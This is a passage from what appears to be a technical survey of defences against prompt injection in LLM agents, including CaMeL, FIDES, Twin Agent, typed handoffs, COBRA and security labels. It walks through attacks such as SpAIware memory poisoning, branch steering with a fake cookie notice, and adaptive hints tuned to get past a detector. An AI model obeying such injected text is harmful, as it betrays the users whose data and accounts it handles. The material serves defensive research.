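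Dongol recommends approving the exact message instead, after which the controller refuses to send anything else. CaMeL's fixed program already prevents the extra message, but a user approving a planned message still needs to see its actual recipient and text, since an attacker may have changed either. A prompt that said only "Send the document to Bob?" would not reveal the altered address.

### Which tasks can a planner complete without seeing the results?

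A planner that can't see any results can complete a task only if the same actions work whatever the results are. Costa and colleagues define this condition precisely. A task t consists of a user's request, a set of tools and a set D of possible starting states of the data, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each state d, let ⟦t⟧d be the set of action sequences that would complete the task, ignoring any queries to a model. The task is data-independent if

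⋂_{d ∈ D} ⟦t⟧d ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence completes the task in every possible state. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

One example of a data-independent task is to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, then sends the variable. These two actions work for any mailbox, as long as a reference to the variable counts as the same argument whatever the variable contains.

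Their example of a data-dependent task is to check the top three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The event should be created only if there is a request, so no single sequence of actions works for both cases.

The Project X task is data-independent, but it needs a quarantined model to write the summary. Costa and colleagues count tasks like this separately in their classification of AgentDojo:

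| Type of task | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Data-independent with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

These percentages imply that about four fifths of AgentDojo's user tasks are data-independent, which suggests that the restriction is less severe than it sounds. However, the benchmark's mix of tasks may not match what people ask of real agents, and the banking and Slack figures are much less encouraging.

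Costa and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o planner that stored untrusted data in variables and could not inspect them, even through a quarantined model. Excluding cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary planner and none against this one. They had switched off all policy checks, so hiding the data was enough to stop these attacks. But with no attack present, this planner completed only 47.5% of the workspace tasks, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary planner.

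The privileged model can still plan some data-dependent tasks if it can anticipate the alternatives. A CaMeL program could use the quarantined model to check whether there is a meeting request, and create an event only if the answer is yes. This permits branch steering, in which untrusted data selects among actions that the plan already allows. An attacker could cause a false calendar event but couldn't make the agent do anything outside the program. Costa and colleagues instead let their planner see the yes-or-no answer and choose its next action.

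Neither method helps much when the agent has to read the data to learn what its task is. For example, a user might ask the agent to complete everything due today in a to-do app, and the agent can't plan the work before it reads the list. Many of the banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Because the user wants the agent to follow them, anyone who can change the file can direct the agent. An agent designed to keep untrusted text from determining its actions will refuse these tasks, and Costa and colleagues count many of their planner's failures on the banking tasks as intended.

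### Other design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) summarises six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected that year. The patterns are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table compares five of them by what each model sees.

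| Pattern | What the model sees when choosing actions | Who reads untrusted text | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request | No model | Nothing |
| Plan-then-execute | The user's request | Possibly the same model, after it has fixed the plan | The content of planned actions |
| Map-reduce | The user's request | A separate model for each item | The answer about the attacker's own item |
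| Dual LLM | The user's request and variable names | The quarantined model | The stored values |
| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | The user's request and tool descriptions | The quarantined model | Values that pass the policies, and the choice of branch |

An action selector can trigger a tool but never receives the result, which makes it the safest and least capable of these patterns. It could open a web page for the user but couldn't summarise the page. It couldn't do the Project X task, because no model would read the emails.

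Plan-then-execute lets the model read tool results only after it has fixed its actions. In Willison's example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, and the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email but can't change who receives it. The same model may both plan the actions and read the calendar, so the protection depends on fixing the plan first, and the controller has to reject any new action the model proposes after reading the calendar.

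Map-reduce gives each untrusted item to a separate model. To send this month's invoices to the accounting department, for example, the agent uses a different model for each file, which answers only whether that file is relevant. The agent then sends the files marked relevant. An attacker could get a malicious file sent to the accountants, but couldn't influence the decision about any other file. The same isolation would stop the attacker's email in Project X from copying details out of the other emails.

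Context minimisation, the remaining pattern, removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it. It can protect against injections from the user as well as from third parties. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The agent translates the request into a database query, then removes the customer's message from the context, so the model that writes the quote sees the offers from the database but not the instruction. Willison was slightly confused by this pattern, but he thinks it works if the returned data can't include any of the customer's original text.

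### Chrome and the Rule of Two

Google has announced a related design for Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers that act for their users. The injected text might be on a malicious site, in third-party content on a legitimate site, or in a user review.

Chrome's design includes a second model that checks every action the agent proposes against the user's goal. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, Google calls this model the User Alignment Critic and isolates it from untrusted web content. This is close to the Dual LLM pattern in reverse, since the isolated model reviews actions instead of choosing them. The agent can react to what it finds on a page, which a fixed plan doesn't allow, but the protection depends on a model's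 judgement. The critic also has to see each proposed action, and if the proposal includes wording copied from a page, an attacker may be able to influence the critic too.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* quotes Google as saying that the agent gets data only from a limited set of origins (roughly, websites) and can pass it only to origins where it may write. The browser can withhold data from all other origins from the model. This limits leaks from one site to another, but it wouldn't by itself stop the Project X attack in a webmail account, because the attacker's instruction requires only the read and write access to the mail site that the agent already needs for its job.

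Meta's approach is a rule for deciding which abilities an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces the problem with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. The rule itself, as quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), says that an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

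- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule applies until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Email-Bot and the Project X agent both have all three properties. Splitting such an agent into two models doesn't necessarily satisfy the rule. In Dongol's example with the private notes, the quarantined model has the first two properties and the privileged model has the third. Neither model has all three, but the notes still leak because the controller sends the quarantined model's output on the privileged model's instructions. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole system.

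A rule that covers one session at a time can miss an attack that persists in saved memory. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, in which a malicious page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, so loading the image sent those messages to the attacker. A later session could seem to have no untrustworthy input unless the developer counted the saved memory as untrustworthy.

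## What can a model that reads untrusted text safely report to the model that acts?

The Project X planner can finish its task without learning anything about the emails, but many agents need some information from the untrusted text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent that repairs software works without any. Its benchmark, SWE-bench-injected, takes 232 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports about public code, and adds an attacker's instruction to each report, such as an order to delete a file. An ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. When one model read the report and another edited the code, with no communication from the reader to the editor, both figures fell to zero.

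The editing model failed because it had a large body of code and no information about what was wrong with it. Neither storing the report in an opaque variable nor fixing the plan in advance would have helped, because the right next edit depends on what the report says. The model that acts therefore has to receive something derived from the report, and the agent's safety depends on the form of that information.

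### Numbers and fixed choices

Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model report only values too simple to contain an instruction. Their method, type-directed privilege separation, permits integers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) and enums, which are choices from a list the developer has vetted. In terms of security labels, each permitted type is an exception that lets the privileged model read something derived from untrusted data.

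The quarantined model can return several of these values together, in what the researchers call a handoff. They enforce the format with a feature, offered by most model providers, that restricts a model's output to a given structure. They also cap the length of any list, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message. The model that acts can send any information to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model has no tools that could do harm.

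One of the three agents built to test the method shops in a simulated store and has to consider customer reviews. The attacker adds text to a review to claim that the product is illegal and that the agent must go back and buy something else. In the protected version, a quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10 that rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews, along with the rest of the product page.

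Another agent arranges meetings by email, and the attacker is a recipient who asks for the user's whole calendar. The quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots. Details such as the location go into an opaque variable, which the controller copies into the calendar entry. A separate model drafts the replies, and the only information it receives from the quarantined model is the resulting choice of times.

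The software-repair agent needs a more complicated handoff. The quarantined model investigates the bug report and returns one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. It describes each region by a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A program replaces each file number with the file's name, using a list made before the run. A planning model that hasn't seen the report then writes three repair plans in prose. Another model reads the report and picks the best plan, but it can return only the plan's number.

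| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, protected | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents had no measurable loss in performance. The bug fixer lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the written explanation in real bug reports. From a line number, the privileged model can learn where to look but not what the code should do instead. The format was also hard to design, and the researchers tested candidates at length on separate tasks before choosing one. The zeros in the last column are expected because the method makes it impossible for the attacker's sentence to reach the privileged model, so they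 were measured mainly as a check.

### False values in the correct format

Restricting the type of a value doesn't make the value true. A malicious reviewer could instruct the quarantined model to return 0 for support, or write a dishonest review. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents neither.

The shopping agent has some protection because it uses medians. If a product has nine honest reviews, one false score barely changes the median, and an attacker would need to write about as many reviews as the honest customers to control it. If the attacker wrote the product's only review, the attacker's score is the median. The privileged model knows the number of reviews, so it can at least be cautious when there are few.

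The bug fixer receives only one report, so it has nothing to average. An attacker who controls the quarantined model could make the agent "repair" code that already works. The attacker could also make the judging model choose the worst of the three plans. Either attack would waste the agent's effort and might damage the software, but neither could make the agent create the extra file that the researchers' injection asked for.

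Structured messages can give a false sense of security. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of messages between agents, reports a test in which one agent gave the next a structured list of what it was allowed to disclose. Leaks increased when the researchers misspelled the list's name, added noise to its format or reversed its meaning. The messages still looked structured, but they protected private information only while their content was correct.

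Cryptographic signatures have the same limit. In an experiment in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model read a user's request and listed its requirements, each as an exact quotation with a rule that software could check. Software signed the list and later compared the agents' final decision with it. The signature prevented attackers who altered the list in transit from causing any decision that broke the user's requirements.

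The attacker could do better by corrupting the list before the software signed it. One hostile line was enough to raise the share of runs that ended in a bad decision:

| Model | Bad decisions without the line | Bad decisions with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. The models were small, and a stronger one might extract the requirements more reliably. Chen and colleagues also tried automatic checks on the list before signing. The checks blocked all of the injected cases but also refused 11.1% to 45.8% of legitimate requests, depending on the model. This result is a best case because they derived the checks' word lists from the same fixed attack texts.

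### Branch steering

A false value is more dangerous when it decides what the agent does next. Suppose the user in the Project X example had said, "If any email reports a serious delay, cancel tomorrow's client demonstration. Otherwise, send the summary to my manager." The mail reader returns only true or false, and the program acts on the answer. An attacker can get the demonstration canceled by sending an email that falsely reports a serious delay. This works even if the email contains no instruction and the agent follows the plan exactly.

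This is branch steering, as in the earlier example of a false calendar event. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a program that anticipates many possible screens. The programs had 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for the same kind of planner on AgentDojo. At many of these branches, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a second model call checks a condition, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The program uses the true-or-false answer to choose its next step.

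The researchers exploited this by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the quarantined model found the fake one and returned its position. The agent then clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Dismissing cookie notices is so common that an attacker can expect this step in almost any plan for using the web.

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch fake cookie notices in advertisements by checking the quarantined model's answers. One check compared the screenshot with the web page's code. It blocked the fake notice in simple advertisements but missed it in HTML5 ones, where the attacker had more control over the code. Another check, which used an independent model to confirm the answer, couldn't reliably tell fake cookie notices from real ones. An advertisement with carefully altered pixels got past it even at a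 setting that raised many false alarms. They conclude that widening such checks to catch more attacks also makes them block more legitimate work.

Limiting what each branch can do may be more effective. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks that include bank transfers and changes to medical doses. Isolating the planner did little against this type of attack. On the cases that ordinary agents could attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a single-model agent and 89.5% of the time against one with an isolated planner.

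The COBRA system attaches limits to each branch of the program before the agent sees any untrusted data. The limits specify which websites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send. Software checks every web request and MCP tool call against these limits, and a branch's permissions expire when the program leaves it. If the task requires an important value that no trusted source provides, the agent asks the user for it while planning. No STEER-Bench attack succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the utility of an earlier system with an isolated planner.

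COBRA's result needs careful reading because the same researchers designed the benchmark and the defence, and they count an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the current branch's limits. Cancelling the client demonstration because of a false report of a delay would presumably break no limit, since the user had authorised that branch. COBRA can stop the attacker from using the branch to cancel a different meeting, but it can't determine whether the delay is real.

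The limits also have to be narrow. On WASP, a benchmark by other researchers, Zingrillo and colleagues first restricted the agent to permitted websites. This stopped the five attacks that contacted other sites, but all 14 that misused a permitted site succeeded. In one of these, the user asked the agent to comment on a software issue, and the injected instruction was to add an access key to the user's code repository on the same site. Restricting the agent to a list of permitted operations stopped all 19 attacks. Two other attacks depended on the meaning of text in a permitted comment, which no rule about operations could check.

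For the client demonstration, the simplest protection would be to ask the user before cancelling. More generally, a designer can assume that the attacker chooses every value the quarantined model returns, and check whether each possible result would be tolerable. Letting the quarantined model pick a recipient from an enum of company employees would be tolerable for a harmless notice, but not for a confidential summary.

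### Summaries with named fields

Many systems let the reading model write prose, but only in named fields. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested how much this helps compared with separating the tools. They used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attack emails came from the prompt injection challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

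In the full defence, a reader agent can read the emails but can't send any. It writes a JSON summary with fields for the sender, the subject, the content and any actions to take. An actor agent that can send email receives only this summary. Cheng and Tsao also tested each half of the defence separately. One test kept the two agents but used an unstructured summary, and the other had a single agent produce JSON while keeping its sending tool.

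| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents without JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with JSON | 0 | 0% |

The 100% in the first row comes from how the attacks were selected. The experiment first ran 22,899 distinct emails against the single agent, which resisted 97.2% of them, and then tested the defences only on the 649 that had succeeded. This is a sensible way to compare defences because it avoids running most of the tests on attacks that already fail. Separating the tools clearly worked better than formatting the text. JSON alone was weakest against attempts to steal budget figures, 28.3% of which still succeeded.

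The selection doesn't show how often the two-agent system would fail in general, because an email that failed against one agent might succeed against two. This could happen if the reader rewrote a clumsy instruction as a convincing entry in the field for actions. Cheng and Tsao estimate a 0.009% success rate over all 22,899 emails for two agents without JSON, but this assumes that no such email exists. They also didn't test attacks written to survive a summary. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that JSON improved the two-agent system. Zero successes in 649 emails is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% for attacks of this kind.

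A further measurement suggests that the full defence relied on the actor's behaviour more than its record of zero successful attacks implies. To count leaks, software searched the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, without blocking any summary. It flagged injected content in 63.7% of them, though that figure may be somewhat too high if it also flagged addresses that belonged in an honest summary. Still, the actor probably received some of the attacker's text in many cases and didn't act on it. The reader can't send email because it has no tool for doing so, but nothing similar guarantees that the actor will ignore an attacker's instructions in the reader's summary.

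A stricter conversion also let some attacks through. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, 2025) describes software that turns messages from outside agents into validated fields of a fixed protocol, which is meant to remove persuasive language and embedded instructions. Together with a second filter on outgoing data, it reduced the success rate of security attacks from 60% to 3%.

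### Twin Agent's short hints

Hu and colleagues limit the length of the report instead of its type. Their Twin Agent has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but can't execute anything, and the Safe Agent can act but never sees that text directly. Before each action, the Explore Agent looks at everything the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint. If the Safe Agent already knows enough to choose a good next step, the Explore Agent sends nothing.

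Sending hints takes less communication than sending a summary because the two agents already share most of their information. In software repair, both can see the code and the output of every command, and only the bug report is hidden from the Safe Agent. One hint might name the function that crashes, and once the Safe Agent has found it, another might give the expected output. The method also avoids the need to design a format for each task, which Jacob and colleagues found difficult.

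The hint can contain any text, so it could carry an injection. The controller truncates or blocks hints over a length limit, which was 100 characters for software repair. A separate detector model then blocks any hint that looks like an attempt to influence the agent. The Safe Agent is also instructed to treat hints as background information and never as commands. The design relies on it being hard for an attacker to write a hint that is short enough to fit, innocent-looking enough to pass the detector and persuasive enough to change what a strong model does.

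| Benchmark | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

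On SWE-bench-injected, Twin Agent solved about three more tasks than the undefended agent, too few to count as an improvement. But it avoided the large loss that Jacob and colleagues saw with typed handoffs, although the two groups used different selections of tasks. The AgentDojo average does not show the decline in the Slack tasks, where utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% even though hints there could be 200 characters long. CaMeL, the plan-first system, scored 30.9% on AgentDojo in the same comparison, and no attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues had cut its planning attempts from ten to three to save computation, and its developers had reported about 35%.

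The attacks in the table used fixed texts not adapted to Twin Agent, so Hu and colleagues designed a stronger attack. First, they had an attacking model write hints of at most 100 characters, try them on the Safe Agent and revise them up to 100 times. They gave this model the detector's exact instructions and told it after each attempt whether its hint had passed. Then they added a line to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of the resulting hints word for word.

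The Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In tests of a single step, the Safe Agent never carried out the attack, but over whole tasks it did so in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. At least one malicious hint had passed the detector in 57 of the tasks. In one failure, the hint contained only a claim that a program file wouldn't load because a certain string was missing from its end, with no command. The Safe Agent looked for evidence of this over several steps and eventually added the string, as the attacker wanted.

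Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, and none of the 55 attempts succeeded. They conclude that the original successes were random. This is somewhat reassuring for a single user, but an attacker can file more than one bug report. If each report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 15 reports would give the attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The real rate may be lower, as the reruns suggest, or higher if the attacker plans a sequence of hints, which the researchers didn't try because of the cost.

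The reruns show that an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time against the same defence, which also weakens the OpenClaw comparison. Some of the 649 emails would probably have failed in a second run against the single agent, so part of the improvement in the other rows may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 649 to 2, but rerunning the single agent would have shown how much it contributed.

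In tests with hint limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints made the agent more useful but also made attacks more successful. The tests measured utility on only 20 tasks, so the general trend is more reliable than the exact figures. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as the undefended agent because it runs two agents at every step.

### Does a narrower channel make an agent safer?

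Hu and colleagues explain their results by arguing that an attack needs a lot of information to override a strong model, while describing a useful next step needs little, so a limit between those amounts should block the attack and let the useful step through. Measuring information also gives a way to compare their hints with typed values.

Suppose the privileged model can receive N different messages, and each arrives without errors. The capacity of the channel, meaning the most information that one message can carry, is

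C = log₂ N bits.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this formula to a language model's output. If software maps every output to one of D permitted values or to one other outcome, such as a rejection, each message carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits. This limit holds even if an attacker completely controls the model, and later processing cannot recover more about the original text than the message contained.

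The shopping agent's two integers from 0 to 10 have 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, so they carry at most log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits. A 100-character hint using the 95 printable ASCII characters has 95¹⁰⁰ possible values, so it carries up to 100 × log₂ 95 ≈ 657 bits. That is about 95 times as much information as a review's scores can carry, and the hint could carry more if it may use other alphabets.

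This difference is per message, and Twin Agent can send a new hint at every step. Twenty hints could carry about 13,000 bits. The Explore Agent also sees the Safe Agent's responses, so an attacker who controlled the Explore Agent could spread a false story over several hints and adjust each one to the previous response. A limit on each hint doesn't prevent this without a limit on the total.

However, capacity is a poor measure of how much harm a message can do. In the client demonstration example, the attacker needs only one bit to cancel the event. The bug fixer's typed handoff can carry much more. In a repository with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, describing one region takes about 34 bits, so five regions take about 170. A message of that length can send the agent to the wrong code. The command "rm main.py" takes only about 66 bits as text, but it could get a file deleted if the privileged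 model obeyed it.

How safe a message is depends on what the receiver does with it. An attacker could encode "rm main.py" in line numbers, but the privileged model would have to notice the code and decode it, and its instructions give it no reason to. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to make this harder. An integer's permitted range matters as well as its type, because without an upper limit a single number can encode any text. But even the number 1 is dangerous if the developer's program interprets it as permission to transfer money.

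The safety of hints depends even more on the model that receives them. It relies on recent models resisting short injections, which Hu and colleagues support with experiments but can't prove. The same 100 characters might succeed against a weaker model, and the attacker in their test succeeded with a false statement about the code that a careful programmer might also have investigated. A shorter limit does seem to make messages of the same kind safer, but counting bits isn't enough to tell which of two different kinds is safer.

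Capacity is more useful for assessing leaks of secrets. A quarantined model that has read a four-digit PIN needs about 13.3 bits to reveal it, so identifying any possible PIN takes two pairs of review scores rather than one. A developer could use this calculation to decide how many answers to allow before a stranger could learn the secret. But it measures only how much could leak, so the controller still needs to know which values came from private data and who will receive them.

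## How do security labels decide which data a model may see and which actions may follow?

The labels used in information-flow control record where a message's content came from and who may read it. Limits on a message's size or type don't give the controller this information.

### Combining labels

An integrity label records whether untrusted sources could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may learn the data. It can be a simple public or secret marking, or a list of permitted readers.

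Labels are ordered from less restrictive to more restrictive, written ⊑. Trusted data (T) may flow into an untrusted result (U) but not the reverse, so T ⊑ U. When a result draws on two sources, its label is the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both, so T ⊔ U = U. Labels with this structure form a lattice.

In the basic agent loop, the Project X context contains both the user's trusted request and the attacker's untrusted email, so its label is T ⊔ U = U. The model's outputs get the same label, so a strict rule blocks the legitimate summary as well as the theft.

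Lists of readers combine by intersection. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a summary of both, because A could learn something about the second document from it, and D could learn something about the first. Lists of possible writers combine by union, because anyone who could alter either document could influence the summary.

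| Label | First document | Second document | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Permitted readers | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C |
| Possible writers | A, B, C | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

Labels also have to follow data into storage. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an agent that appends a medical file from an outside database to a hospital's own notes and sends the result to a doctor. The outside file contains an instruction to send everything to an attacker. The agent joins the files without reading them, so the instruction has no effect until the agent opens the combined file. If that file kept only the label of the hospital's notes, the agent would treat the attacker's text as trusted.

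### FIDES step by step

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each item a label for integrity and another for confidentiality. It stores untrusted or confidential results in opaque variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern, but only when showing them to the planner would make the context's label more restrictive. For Project X, it works like this:

1. The controller labels the system message and the user's request as trusted and public. The context starts with the same label.
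2. The planner asks for recent emails on Project X. The request inherits the context's label, so it is trusted.
3. The mail tool returns the emails with a label on each field. The controller compares each label with the context's label. It stores the untrusted message bodies in variables and shows the planner only their names, so the context stays trusted.
4. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the stored bodies. The controller saves the summary in a new variable, labelled with the join of the labels of everything that went into it.
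5. The planner asks to send that variable to the manager. The controller checks the request against the policy, inserts the text and sends the email.

The planner can also open a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. If the planner read the attacker's email in full, it could no longer take any action that requires a trusted context. It can avoid this by asking the quarantined model a question and specifying the form of the answer, such as true or false. FIDES includes this form in the label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

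boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy could then let the planner act on an untrusted boolean but not on untrusted free text. This builds the typed reports of the previous section into the label system and has the same weakness, since an incorrect boolean can still lead the agent to take the wrong branch.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second permits a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. The second policy doesn't stop an injected instruction from choosing the action, but it limits who can receive the data.

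The strict form of the integrity policy would block the Project X summary, which is untrusted because it derives from the emails. FIDES can instead use a looser form, in which the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the body need not be. The agent can then send the summary, but the attacker can influence what the manager reads.

f-secure, an earlier system by Wu and colleagues, is less flexible than FIDES. Its planner writes one structured step at a time, and separate software carries out each step and stores the result. A security monitor lets the planner read a stored result only if no untrusted source influenced it. If the planner tries to load an untrusted document, the monitor blocks the attempt, and the planner has to instruct a separate model to summarise the document without reading the document itself. FIDES would let the planner read the document and then restrict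 what it could do next.

Wu and colleagues prove that the design of their system, f-secure, prevents an attacker from influencing the plan in any way. Costa and colleagues object that the implementation still lets untrusted data affect plans indirectly. This could happen when a step fails, because f-secure then asks the planner for a new one. An attacker who can make a step fail can therefore cause the plan to change, even if the planner never reads the attacker's text.

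### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in 2025. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last column gives the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

| Planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
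| Ordinary | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Policy checks stopped every attack against both planners. FIDES loses less utility when the checks are on because its context usually stays trusted. With checks on, it completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner, averaged over the four suites. The exception was travel, where many of the tools can run in an untrusted context, so hiding data only made the work harder. With checks off, FIDES allowed 21 attacks because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing.

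Some of the lost utility came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. It confused their names, or called tools it didn't need, which lowered the context's integrity. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better. With o1 and checks on, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary planner grew to 16 points, and its success on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. With checks off, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind an ordinary o1 agent.

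The results of zero successful attacks depend on the policy and on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They didn't count an injected Slack message as a successful attack if it contained no link and disclosed nothing confidential, because their policy allowed such messages. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels relied on knowing in advance where the attacker would write. They also hid data only on the basis of integrity and didn't test the typed answers, so the results don't show how well typed answers work.

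One banking task shows how much the labels matter. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines from the model but showed it the amounts, which FIDES labelled trusted. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but whoever makes a payment chooses its amount as well as its subject, so a stranger could probably have triggered the change.

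### Labels in a typed programming language

GPT-4o and o1 are old models now, and later work has extended FIDES or built on other information-flow software. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), one extension, Prudentia, lets the user endorse data or approve single actions while the agent is running. The paper itself takes a different approach, using a programming language that already has tools for controlling information flow.

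The ELBA system has the agent write programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have. The developer chooses the type that the agent's program must have. If the type allows only certain operations, a program that tries anything else, such as writing directly to a file, fails the type check and never runs. ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again.

To control information flow, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library. The type check ensures that the agent's program can affect the outside world only through LIO's operations, and LIO checks the labels while the program runs. Each computation has a current label that becomes more restrictive as it reads data. If a program downloads a page from an unknown site and then tries to write to a place that requires the user's own integrity, it stops with an error.

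An agent in ELBA can start a second agent in an isolated computation. The second agent's label changes as it reads untrusted text, but its result comes back as a labelled value that the first agent can pass on without reading. This resembles the Dual LLM pattern, except that the second agent may keep its tools, and label checks determine which of them it can still use after reading untrusted text.

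Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack suite with four recent models. None of the suite's 105 standard attacks succeeded, even with the policies off, so this test could not show whether the labels helped. They then simulated a complete takeover by replacing an agent's whole prompt with the attacker's text whenever the agent received text containing the attacker's marker. Each model faced 735 of these attacks.

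| Model | Attack success, policies off | Attack success, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

This is a better test of labels than most because the result doesn't depend on whether a particular wording persuades a particular model. It also shows that stronger models still complete fewer tasks under the policies. The share of completed tasks fell by 23 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the blocked behaviour was legitimate.

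With policies on and no attack, ELBA reportedly completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL, the plan-first system. That advantage may not be stable, since Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, cite 8 of 21 tasks completed, against CaMeL's 7, for a Haskell implementation of ELBA's approach, which they call TypeGuard.

### Over-tainting and three proposed remedies

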